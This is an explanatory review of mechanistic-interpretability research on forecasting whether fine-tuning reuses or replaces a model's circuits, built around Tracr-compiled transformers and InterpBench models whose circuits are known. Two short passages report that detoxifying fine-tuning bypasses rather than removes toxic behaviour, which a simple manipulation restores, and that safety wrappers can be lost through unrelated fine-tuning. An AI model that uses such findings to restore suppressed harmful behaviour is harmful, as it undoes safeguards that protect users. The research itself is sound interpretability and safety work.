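# Testing forecasts of what fine-tuning does to a model's mechanisms, using models whose circuits are known

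## What do reuse and replacement mean, and why test forecasts on a known circuit?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples. Developers use it to turn general language models into assistants, teach them specialist tasks and suppress unwanted behaviour. The fine-tuned network may handle its new task with mechanisms it already had (reuse), or training may have put other mechanisms in their place (replacement). Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks carry out, would like to forecast which will happen before training starts. Checking such a forecast requires knowing the mechanisms before and after fine-tuning, and in an ordinary language model nobody knows either for certain. Researchers could instead make the forecast about a small model whose inner workings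 are known because someone built them in. Researchers have fine-tuned such models, and others have forecast the inner workings of ordinary ones. As of December 2026, however, no published study appears to have scored advance forecasts of reuse or replacement on a circuit compiled from a written program.

### Transformers, circuits and mechanisms

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms that much later work adopted. Each position in the text has a running vector, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier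 layers. The stream works as a shared memory and does no computing itself. A later layer can use what an earlier one wrote, unless a layer in between cancels it.

The model alternates between attention layers and *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several *attention heads* that run in parallel, and each head moves information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ it can read from, and adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which positions the head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies, and training can change one without the other. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function such as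 setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights. Pretraining sets them through a great many small adjustments as the model is trained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustments on new data. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the term only for training on a smaller dataset at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that is often 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the pretraining rate. Such small adjustments give some reason to expect the model's existing mechanisms to survive.

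A *circuit* is the set of components, and the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph containing at least one path from inputs to outputs. The *mechanism* is the algorithm that the circuit carries out, described by its intermediate variables and steps. Fine-tuning can in principle change one without the other. The algorithm may move to other heads, or the same heads may come to run a different algorithm.

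### Four outcomes of fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues began with three hypotheses about what fine-tuning does to a pretrained ability. It might add a minimal transformation on top of the ability, delete it, or amplify the use of another relevant ability. The old ability can also stay in the weights while the output no longer depends on it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) reported this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, after training GPT2-medium, a small language model, on pairs of preferred and rejected texts to make it less toxic. The pretrained capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and a simple manipulation brought the toxic behaviour back.

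A letter-counting example, extended from one that Jain and colleagues use, illustrates the differences. Suppose a small model is asked how many times a named letter appears in the string that follows. Its pretrained circuit compares each letter of the string with the named letter and adds up the matches. Pretraining contained many questions about *a* and few about *b*, so the circuit responds only weakly to *b* and often miscounts it. A developer then fine-tunes the model on questions about *b* alone. By accident, every string in the new data consists of *a*'s and *b*'s and has exactly one more *b* than *a*, as in *abb* and *aabbb*.

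In *amplified reuse*, training strengthens the weak response to *b*, and the circuit otherwise works as before. In *wrapped reuse*, the circuit counts *a*'s, as it mostly did in pretraining, and a small new component near the output adds one to every answer. Jain and colleagues call that component a *wrapper*. If $f$ is the pretrained ability and $g$ the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$. In *bypass*, a new mechanism elsewhere in the network adds one to the string's length and halves the result, without using the letters. The old counter stays intact but is unused when the question is about *b*. In *overwriting*, training changes the old counter's weights so that it counts *b*'s whichever letter the question names.

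On the fine-tuning data nobody could tell these four models apart. On a string with five *a*'s and two *b*'s they separate:

| Outcome | *b*'s in *abb* | *b*'s in *aaaaabb* | *a*'s in *aaaaabb* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified reuse | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Wrapped reuse | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Bypass | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Overwriting | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows are forms of reuse, and the last two are forms of replacement. Jain and colleagues use two more terms to explain why the wrapper goes wrong. A pretrained ability is *strongly relevant* to the new task if some transformation of it gives correct answers on all the inputs the fine-tuning data were meant to represent, and *weakly relevant* if it does so only on the fine-tuning examples themselves. For example, counting *a*'s is weakly relevant to counting *b*'s.

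Telling the mechanisms apart is harder than the table suggests. If the bypassing mechanism had learned to count *b*'s instead of measuring length, it would have answered 2 and 5, just as amplified reuse does, and no test string would have revealed the difference. Distinguishing them would then require switching off the old counter inside the model, which would break the answers about *b* under amplified reuse but not under bypass.

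This distinction matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model to be safer, because a wrapped or bypassed ability is still in the model, while an overwritten one has to be learned again. Jain and colleagues warn that developers may accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on a task that looks unrelated.

### Forecasting a mechanism

Predicting how *well* a fine-tuned model will do is a different and easier problem. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) feeds a statistical predictor 24 features of each planned run, some taken from the dataset and some from a trial of 100 training steps. On 370 held-out runs, 95.1% of the predictions fell within three percentage points of the true score. One can always find the true score by finishing the training run and counting the model's right answers on the test.

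That kind of forecast does not describe the mechanism. All four letter-counting models score 100% on fresh strings of the fine-tuning type, so even a perfect accuracy forecast would not distinguish them. The problem also arises outside this invented example. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts that networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) can end up with qualitatively different algorithms after small changes in training settings or starting weights, and that some run several imperfect versions side by side. If such small details can change the result, a sensible forecast of mechanism will usually be a probability rather than a yes or no.

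The forecast also has to be made before the result is known, because almost any outcome of the letter example can be explained afterward. If a wrapper appears, we can say that the counter for *a* was strong and the shortcut was easy to learn. If amplified reuse appears, we can say that the circuit already had a place for *b* and only needed strengthening. Both explanations rely on facts about the pretrained model that were visible beforehand, but those facts support opposite predictions. *Reproducibility* (2025), which deals with research practice in AI governance, uses the word "postdiction" for an after-the-fact account presented as a prediction, and links it to overconfidence and false positives. It recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned experiments before running them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further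 and treats successful advance prediction as the strongest test of an account of a model's internals.

The practice has reached fine-tuning research. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) lists 70 predictions registered with numerical thresholds for its original experiments, reports the outcome of each, and keeps unregistered analyses separate. Some predictions failed outright. One experiment was predicted to end within 5 of a comparison model but ended 12.6 below it. It is much harder to check a prediction that the old circuit still performs the task than one about a score or a loss, because there is no equivalent number to read off.

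### The missing answer key

Researchers estimate which components form a circuit in a trained model by interfering with them, one at a time or in groups, and recording how the output changes. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tracr* that because the programs transformers learn are usually unknown, it is unclear whether an interpretation has succeeded. This uncertainty affects a test of a fine-tuning forecast twice, because the circuit has to be identified both before and after training. If the forecast and the measured change disagree, the forecast may be wrong, or either measurement may be.

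The measurement error can be large. Two standard ways of disabling a neuron are to set its activation to zero and to replace it with an activation recorded on another input. In one experiment on pretrained language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Better measurement methods might not settle every case either, because Méloux and colleagues found several incompatible explanations that all fit a single tiny network perfectly.

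The most direct attempt so far to forecast a circuit in a real model has this problem. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe *Beyond Static Interpretability* as the first work, to their knowledge, to predict what interpretability tools will find after fine-tuning. They train Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, very briefly on 1% of the data, then extrapolate from the direction in which the weights move to estimate how important each component will be once training is complete. Across four tasks, their predicted top 50 components and the top 50 measured in the fully fine-tuned model shared 28% to 36% of their members. A list taken from the model before fine-tuning shared 18% to 24% with the measured list.

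The forecast beat the assumption that nothing changes, but still missed about two thirds of the list. How serious that is depends on the accuracy of the list, which comes from attribution patching, a fast approximation to the interventions described above. Chen, Zhu and Wang call the list a robust ground truth because the fine-tuned model reaches 100% accuracy. But perfect accuracy shows only that the model has some working mechanism, not that attribution patching has found it. They did check that their *predicted* ranking stays fairly stable when the random choices in their procedure change, which is reassuring about the forecast but doesn't test the list. The overlap figures also don't come from a blind forecast, because in the main procedure they chose how far to extrapolate on each task by comparing candidate distances with the fully fine-tuned model.

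Conflicting findings are also hard to reconcile without a known circuit to check them against. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked estimated circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B throughout fine-tuning. The circuits shifted substantially, far more in attention than in MLP layers, even on tasks the model had already mastered. Their main measure adds up the change in causal effect over all connections between components, so it rises both when training replaces a circuit and when it strengthens the same connections, which is amplified reuse. They also report that many critical components were new, but that finding again depends on estimated circuits.

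Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about a different behaviour, the tendency of models to drop a correct answer when a user hints at a wrong one. In three models, resetting eight attention heads undid 69% to 92% of these switches, against at most 8% for random heads. Putting the pretrained query and output weights of these heads back into a post-trained model barely altered the behaviour. They conclude that the circuit predates post-training, which mostly changes when and how strongly the model uses it. Older work on how Llama models keep track of objects in a text also found largely the same circuit in use before and after fine-tuning. Hint-following may survive training better than the tasks in *Navigating by Old Maps*, or the findings may differ because the studies used different instruments, and neither study can settle which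 explanation is right.

Gupta and colleagues also show how a measurement can undermine a careful test. They decided in advance that the test would pass only if exchanging attention patterns between two successive versions of a model in six chosen middle layers shifted behaviour more than twice as much as the same exchange in random layers. The test failed at first in Tulu-3-8B. Some of the random sets included a layer containing an important head of the circuit under study, and those sets shifted behaviour about as much as the chosen layers did. New controls that avoided that layer had little effect. The fix is plausible, but it relied on an estimate of where the circuit was.

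*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a paper on which rules survive pretraining, keeps a register of predictions with a useful third mark besides "passed" and "failed". This mark is for predictions that can't be scored because the instrument or the intervention did not pass a validity check. A trustworthy validity check is hard to find, but for circuit-finding tools the obvious one is to test them on a model whose circuit is already known.

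Starting from a known circuit removes the uncertainty about the mechanism before fine-tuning. Researchers still have to measure the mechanism afterwards, because training has altered the weights and the resulting circuit is unknown. But they can first test their measurement method on the pretrained model, compare its output with the known circuit, and discard the method if it does badly. They also know which parts to switch off, which was enough to distinguish amplified reuse from bypass in the letter example. A method that works well on the original circuit could still fail on the fine-tuned one.

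### Kinds of testbed

The more realistic the available models are, the less exactly researchers know their mechanisms. Compiled transformers are the most exactly known, because Lindner and colleagues' tool Tracr computes their weights directly from a human-readable program. *InterpBench* (2024) supplies 85 transformers trained to follow the circuits of Tracr programs, using a method called strict interchange intervention training, and one more that follows a simplified circuit proposed for GPT-2. With toy tasks, researchers know the task but not the circuit. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, small models learn simple copying tasks, and the order of the pretraining material affects which circuitry they form. Artificial languages, such as the nested strings that Jain and colleagues generate from probabilistic grammars, are closer in structure to real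 text, and the researcher still knows every rule behind the data. The models most like ordinary language models are the small networks that Jain and colleagues trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories. They controlled which story features appeared in pretraining but had to look for the mechanism themselves.

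## How is a program compiled into a transformer?

Tracr turns a program into a transformer's weights, much as an ordinary compiler turns source code into machine instructions. The program must be written in a restricted language because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can move information between positions only through attention.

### RASP

The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language that *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed as a model of how transformers compute. Its basic objects are *sequence operations*, functions that take the input string and return one value for each position. Two are built in: `tokens` returns the string itself, and `indices` numbers its positions from zero. Programmers build all the others from these.

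An *elementwise* operation computes a new value at each position from values already there. Moving information between positions takes two instructions. `select` compares every pair of positions and records a yes or no for each pair in a square table, called a selector. For each row of the table, `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions marked yes. For example, `select(indices, indices, <=)` lets each position read from itself and all earlier positions. Aggregating the values 10, 20 and 30 with that selector gives 10, 15 and 20.

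| RASP element | Example | Transformer part |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence operation | `indices` on *hello* gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Contents of the residual stream |
| Elementwise operation | `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | MLP layer |
| `select` | Each position reads from all earlier ones | A head's attention weights |
| `aggregate` | Average of the selected values | What the head copies and adds to the stream |

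RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a standard transformer applies a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but they didn't calculate the weights.

### Tracr's six steps

Lindner and colleagues supplied that calculation. Their main example, `frac_prevs`, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are *x*:

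```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles it as follows.

1. It traces the program into a graph that starts from `tokens` and `indices` and ends at the output. Here the graph has two operations to carry out, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.
2. It lists the values that each operation can return. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are both finite, so the list is too, though it may include values that never occur.
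3. It translates each operation separately. Elementwise operations become small MLPs, which act as lookup tables for categories and as piecewise linear approximations for numbers. A `select` and its `aggregate` become an attention head. The selector fixes the matrix $W_{QK}$, which determines the attention weights, and the aggregation fixes what the head copies.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers so that each comes after everything it depends on. The method relies on rules of thumb, so the model is correct but sometimes larger than necessary.
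5. It builds the residual stream by giving every variable its own dimensions, which no other variable may use in any layer.
6. It merges pieces that run in parallel and writes everything out as standard weight matrices.

Tracr accepts slightly less than full RASP. Programmers must mark each variable as categorical or numerical. Tracr stores a categorical value as a *one-hot* code, with a 1 in the slot for that value and 0 in the others. It stores a number as the size of a single entry. Every input must also begin with a special start token, which gives a head something harmless to attend to when it has nothing to select, because attention weights always sum to one.

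Tracr also rejects most combinations of selectors, because the language has to closely match what attention heads can compute. Suppose a head should read from positions that meet condition A *or* condition B. Adding the two attention scores gives 2 where both conditions hold and 1 where only one does. Tracr multiplies scores by 100 to make attention nearly all-or-nothing. With scores of 200 and 100, the head would ignore every position that meets just one condition.

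### Working through `frac_prevs`

When the compiled model reads the input *x a c x*, preceded by the start token, its residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the one-hot codes for the token and its position, plus a constant 1. The other two, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, start at zero.

The model has four layers, but the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. They exist only because the architecture always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. The first MLP layer writes 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is *x*. The second attention layer then averages `is_x` over the current and earlier positions and writes the result into `frac_prevs`.

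| Token | `is_x` | Values the head averages | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| *c* | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| *x* | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The head does the averaging with an ordinary softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. At *c*, the head's scores are 100 for each of the first three tokens, 0 for the final *x* and 50 for the start token. The three selected tokens each get a weight of one third, to more than 20 decimal places. The start token gets less than $10^{-22}$ and the final *x* about $10^{-44}$.

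Counting uses a variation of this head in which the start token also scores 100. The start token then shares the attention equally with the $w$ selected tokens and receives a weight of $1/(1+w)$. The head copies that weight into the stream, and an MLP layer converts it back into $w$. For example, three matches give a weight of 1/4, which the MLP turns into 3. RASP calls this operation `selector_width`, and Jain and colleagues used it to build the counters they later fine-tuned.

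### What the researcher knows afterwards

The researcher now knows every variable, the dimensions that hold it, the component that writes it and the components that read it, and can use this to make exact predictions. Setting `is_x` to zero before the second attention layer must make every output of `frac_prevs` zero, and changing the slot for the token *b* at that point must have no effect.

More than one program may describe the same compiled circuit. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random programs with their compiled weights and trained another network to recover the program from the weights. On 1,000 new programs, the network reproduced the code exactly in 26% of cases, but 73% of its answers computed the right function. One apparent mistake replaced a variable's absolute value with "the value if positive, otherwise zero",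 but the variable was a count, which is never negative, so the result was the same. Thurnherr and Riesen add that different programs may compile to identical weights. Forecasts about a compiled model are therefore better stated in terms of variables and connections than lines of code.

### How compiled weights differ from learned ones

Compiled models lack layer normalisation, which most transformers use to rescale the residual stream before a layer reads it. Most of their weights are zero, whereas Thurnherr and Riesen describe trained weights as dense and unstructured. Each variable keeps its own subspace throughout the network, even in layers that never use it, while real models probably reuse dimensions for several features. In Tracr models, the variables also line up with individual entries of the stream, so a researcher can read them directly. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists further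 mismatches with current architectures, which often encode positions differently and omit the constant terms that Tracr's MLPs need. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled models as a minimum bar for interpretability tools.

The algorithm may be unnatural too. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks for which they had written programs. For reversing a string and counting tokens, the trained models' attention patterns closely resembled those of the programs. But their sorting program needs two layers, while one-layer models trained to sort averaged 99.0% accuracy, apparently by counting how often each token occurs and writing out the sorted string from the counts. A compiled sorter thus runs an algorithm that training might not have produced, and fine-tuning could move it towards one that training tends to produce.

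Later compilers relax some of these limits. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) adds loops and replaces Tracr's full lookup tables with short lists of rules. Its program for SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, has more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of variable values but compiles to fewer than 2,000 hidden MLP units. ALTA models still have no layer normalisation. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler for a language that can express any computation, but the compiler produces a modified transformer.

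Several 2026 projects put compiled parts inside pretrained language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists compilers that build a processor or a file system into Qwen models. This gives the compiled part a realistic setting, but the host model's own mechanisms remain unknown. Frontier language models can also write weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), one such model produced a game-playing network. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were non-zero, and many of those were so large that the units worked as on/off switches. Sparse, extreme weights evidently come from translating rules into a network, and not just from Tracr's method.

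### Can such a model be fine-tuned normally?

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, so it can't move a weight whose gradient is zero. This matters for compiled models because their attention is *saturated*. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) defines this as attention spread evenly over the top-scoring positions, with none on the rest, and describes it as the limit that softmax approaches as weights grow.

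The effect on gradients follows from a short calculation. Let a head's output be $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$, where $A_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ the value there. The derivative of the output with respect to the score $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(v_j - o).$$

At *c* in the example, the output is 1/3. The derivatives are 2/9 for the first *x* and −1/9 each for *a* and *c*, so training can easily change how much each of these tokens counts. The derivative for the final *x* is around $10^{-44}$, so the gradient would barely move the model toward reading from that token, even if doing so would solve the new task.

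When a head selects a single position, its attention scores get almost no gradient. Its output equals the value at that position, so $v_j - o$ is zero there, and $A_j$ is practically zero everywhere else. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes this as complete gradient vanishing. According to *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023), uniform attention can also leave the weights that set the scores with little gradient. By the formula above, this happens when all the averaged values are the same, as they are for `frac_prevs` on a string with no *x*. Training can still change what such heads copy, as well as the MLP layers.

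Zero weights cause a similar problem. The gradient of a weight going into a hidden unit is proportional to the weights coming out of that unit, and the gradient of a weight coming out is proportional to the unit's activity. If all these weights are zero, their gradients are also zero and training doesn't change them. The two idle layers of `frac_prevs` would therefore stay idle if all their weights were zero.

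Both effects should favour reuse, because a bypassing mechanism would need spare components and new attention patterns, which gradients hardly reach in a compiled model. A forecast of reuse for an unmodified Tracr model could therefore be right for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary networks. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) proves that, in an idealised setting, training also drives attention towards saturation on a single position. But ordinary training approaches that limit gradually, whereas a compiled model starts out practically there.

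Nobody appears to have published measurements of gradients through compiled attention heads. The closest evidence is a brief report by Jain and colleagues of a different problem in their own fine-tuning runs. The sparse weights often made training unstable, with sudden spikes in the gradient, especially under adaptive optimisers. These optimisers divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a weight whose gradient has been tiny can suddenly take a large step, which may explain the instability.

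Jain and colleagues dealt with it by adding Gaussian noise, drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.001)$, to the compiled weights and switching to plain gradient descent with momentum. The noise did not reduce the model's accuracy, and it gives idle components small non-zero weights, so they can start to learn. But it is probably far too weak to close a gap of 100 between attention scores, so the bias against new attention patterns may well remain. The noisy model is also no longer exactly the one Tracr produced, so a careful study would check the known circuit again before fine-tuning.

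A compiled program can also be too deep to train easily. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) wanted a trainable transformer that could start from ALTA's weights for the parity task, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. Their program handles one position per layer and needed 42 layers, but they could not train models with 40 or more layers without some form of normalisation. They therefore passed the stream through tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. They rewrote the compiler to match, encoding categories as −1s and 1s and using larger weights to push the outputs towards the ends of that range.

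The model with compiled starting weights classified every string of 21 to 40 digits correctly. Models that started from random weights and trained on strings of up to 20 digits classified only 56% to 60% of these longer strings correctly, although they fitted their training data perfectly. Compiled weights can therefore work in a trainable, normalised network. But the program had been written for this task, so the result doesn't show what happens when the task changes.

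The earlier ALTA paper offers some theory on which compiled weights are likely to survive further training. A set of rules is *minimal* for a dataset if removing any rule, or any condition within a rule, would change an output on that data. The paper proves that if the rules are minimal, the compiled MLP weights are a local optimum in the limited sense that a small change to any single weight increases the loss. If the rules are not minimal, some weights can change freely without affecting any prediction on the data. For example, fine-tuning a counter only on short strings would not protect its rules for large counts, because the data never uses them. The theorems assume a loss that rewards copying the program's intermediate steps and penalises large weights, so they don't directly cover fine-tuning on answers alone.

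### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues did train part of a compiled model, though to shrink it and not to teach it a new task. They wanted to study *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. They added a single matrix $W$ that squeezes the residual stream from $D$ dimensions down to $d$. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through $W$ and reads from it through the transpose of $W$. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only $W$, for 300,000 steps, to minimise

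$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ measures errors in the final answer, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_i$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in the original and compressed models. The second term penalises the compressed model for departing from the original computation at any layer.

For `frac_prevs`, the researchers could compress the stream from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but performance declined below 6. Because they knew what every original dimension meant, they could see how $W$ mapped each one. In a version with eight dimensions, the slot for the token *x*, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept directions of their own, while the slots for *a*, *b* and *c*, which the task doesn't need, disappeared. The position codes overlapped, as earlier work on superposition would predict for features that never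 occur together. The slot for *x* and `is_x` also shared some space, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions of greatest variation, did not similarly preserve the variables that the task depends on.

The second program, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of distinct numbers. It counts how many tokens are less than or equal to each token, which gives that token's place in the sorted list. It stores the place in the variable `target_pos`, and a second attention layer moves each token there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs did not match those of the original. The average cosine similarity between the two models' outputs, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, stayed at about 0.8.

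Lindner and colleagues traced the mismatch to `target_pos`. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot code, so the fourth of five positions is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The compressed model seems to store it as a single number that increases with position. Either code can send a token to the right position, so the sorted list comes out the same and the change can't be detected from accuracy. Training altered a known mechanism even though it could adjust only $W$ and the loss penalised every departure from the original layers.

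This is a small case, and the evidence for the new code comes from inspecting average layer outputs, not from intervening on the variable. Whether it counts as reuse depends on how closely one describes the mechanism. The model still appears to work out each token's place and then move the token. However, a researcher whose tool searched for the old one-hot code would conclude that the variable had gone and might report a replacement. Anyone scoring a forecast would need to decide beforehand whether a change of code counts as reuse or replacement. Lindner and colleagues considered the result a setback for the compiler, because Tracr's labels for each dimension are no longer an exact ground truth once the model has been compressed.

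## Can a known circuit be put into realistic weights?

Researchers can use gradient descent to find weights that implement a program, rather than calculating them from the program as Tracr does. They train a transformer from scratch to give the program's answers while storing each of the program's variables in a component chosen beforehand. If this works, the weights look learned and the researchers still know the circuit. Others have planted circuits in pretrained language models, either by training them further or by calculating extra weights.

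### Training a network to follow a circuit

The training relies on *interchange interventions*. A researcher runs a model on one input, the base, while setting an internal variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. For example, the program `frac_prevs` computes the fraction of tokens so far that are *x*, so its final output for the base string *x a c* is 1/3. On the source string *x x c*, the variable `is_x` takes the values 1, 1 and 0. Running the program on *x a c* with those values of `is_x` changes the final output to 2/3.

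Geiger and colleagues turned this operation into a training method in 2022, called interchange intervention training (IIT). The researcher assigns each variable of the program to a component of the new network, makes the same swap in both models, and penalises any difference between their outputs. If the first MLP stands for `is_x`, for example, the network must answer 2/3 when that MLP's activations come from *x x c* and the input is *x a c*. The loss is

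$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big),$$

where $M^H$ is the model with the known circuit, $M^L$ is the network in training, $b$ and $s$ are the base and source inputs, $V^H$ is a variable of the known circuit, and $\Pi(V^H)$ is the set of components assigned to it.

IIT never intervenes on components that have no variable assigned to them, so these may still do part of the computation. *InterpBench* illustrates this with a network of three nodes that should compute $3x + 2$, where only one node belongs to the circuit. Such a network could go wrong by spreading the computation over all three nodes. Node A, the circuit node, outputs $x$. Node B doubles A's output, node C outputs 2 for every input, and the network adds all three. The table shows what happens for the base $x = 1$ and the source $x = 4$.

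| Node set to its source value | A | B | C | Network's output | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

IIT tests only swapping A, and the network passes. But swapping B shows that B contributes two thirds of the $3x$. A researcher who trusted the labels would believe that A computed the whole function. If fine-tuning later changed B, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the mechanism had stayed the same.

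*Strict* interchange intervention training (SIIT) also swaps the components outside the circuit and requires the answer to stay correct:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big).$$

Here $V^L$ is a component with no variable assigned to it, and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base input. This strictness loss penalises the network above for the 11 in the third row. It doesn't penalise C, which supplies part of every answer but never varies. A component outside the circuit can therefore still make a constant contribution.

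The full objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} + w_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} + w_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}}.$$

The behaviour loss compares the network's answer with the correct one without any intervention. For the 16 models in their main evaluation, the team updated the network's weights on each part of the loss in turn, with $w_1$ and $w_3$ set to 1 and $w_2$ between 0.4 and 10. For 69 later models they minimised the sum of the parts, which made training more stable. They also swapped a random half of the outside components at once. When training swaps only one at a time, the others can learn to become active and compensate, and the loss does not penalise this *backup behaviour*.

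### The InterpBench models

This procedure produced all 86 models in *InterpBench*. In the 85 that follow Tracr programs, each layer of the compiled model corresponds to one layer of the new network. Tracr usually needs one or two attention heads per layer, but the new layers have up to four, and the team randomly chose which of them would hold the circuit's heads. A bypass could form in the spare heads during fine-tuning. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

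The team trained the 16 main models until they scored 100% on two measures, both computed on held-out validation inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps inside the circuit after which the network and the compiled model give the same output. The strict version of this measure is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the network's output unchanged. Many of the later models score slightly below 100%. One that counts the letter *a* in a string, much like the counter in the earlier fine-tuning example, scores 100% on the first measure and 99.94% on the second.

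Without the strictness loss, the circuits were often wrong. Swapping some components outside the circuit frequently changed the answer in networks trained with plain IIT, but almost never did in the strict models. The worst strict model was `frac_prevs`, where swapping one such component shifted the answer by at least 0.05 in 9% of tests.

Replacing a single outside component's output with its average over the dataset again had almost no effect, but setting the output to zero often mattered. In a model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed the answer in 75% of tests, and zeroing the one with the largest effect changed it every time. Most of the outside components with large effects barely vary from input to input, so they may act like node C in the example, whose removal would turn every 5 into a 3. The team could not explain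 a few others. They concede that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can push a network into states it never normally enters.

The team also replaced all the components outside the circuit with their averages at once, so that only the circuit responded to the input. The classification models still got between 63% and 100% of answers right. None of the `frac_prevs` model's answers were within 0.05 of the right one, and only 84% were within 0.25, a wide margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. The team suggest that so many simultaneous changes push the activations out of their normal range. These 16 models were also never trained with several swaps at once.

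This affects tests of whether a fine-tuned model reuses its old circuit. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes the `frac_prevs` model, averages out everything except the old circuit, and gets wrong answers. The researcher might conclude that fine-tuning replaced the circuit, but the model already fails the same test before fine-tuning.

The labels are also coarser than Tracr's, which go down to single dimensions of the residual stream. SIIT only determines which head or MLP is responsible for each variable. A head can use its attention pattern, the information it copies, or both, and the training doesn't constrain which. So even before fine-tuning, the researcher knows the circuit but not exactly how each component works.

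### How realistic are they?

*InterpBench* compares its models with "natural" ones, trained on the same tasks using only correct answers. One comparison, for the `frac_prevs` models, uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to measure how much the distribution of weights differs from the natural model's. The divergence is 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the strict model.

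The other comparison used ACDC, a tool that searches for circuits by removing connections that seem unimportant. The team ran it at a range of thresholds, replaced the outputs of the components it rejected each time with their averages, and recorded how accurate the rest of the model was. Over five tasks, the strict models' accuracies had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of the natural models, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr models.

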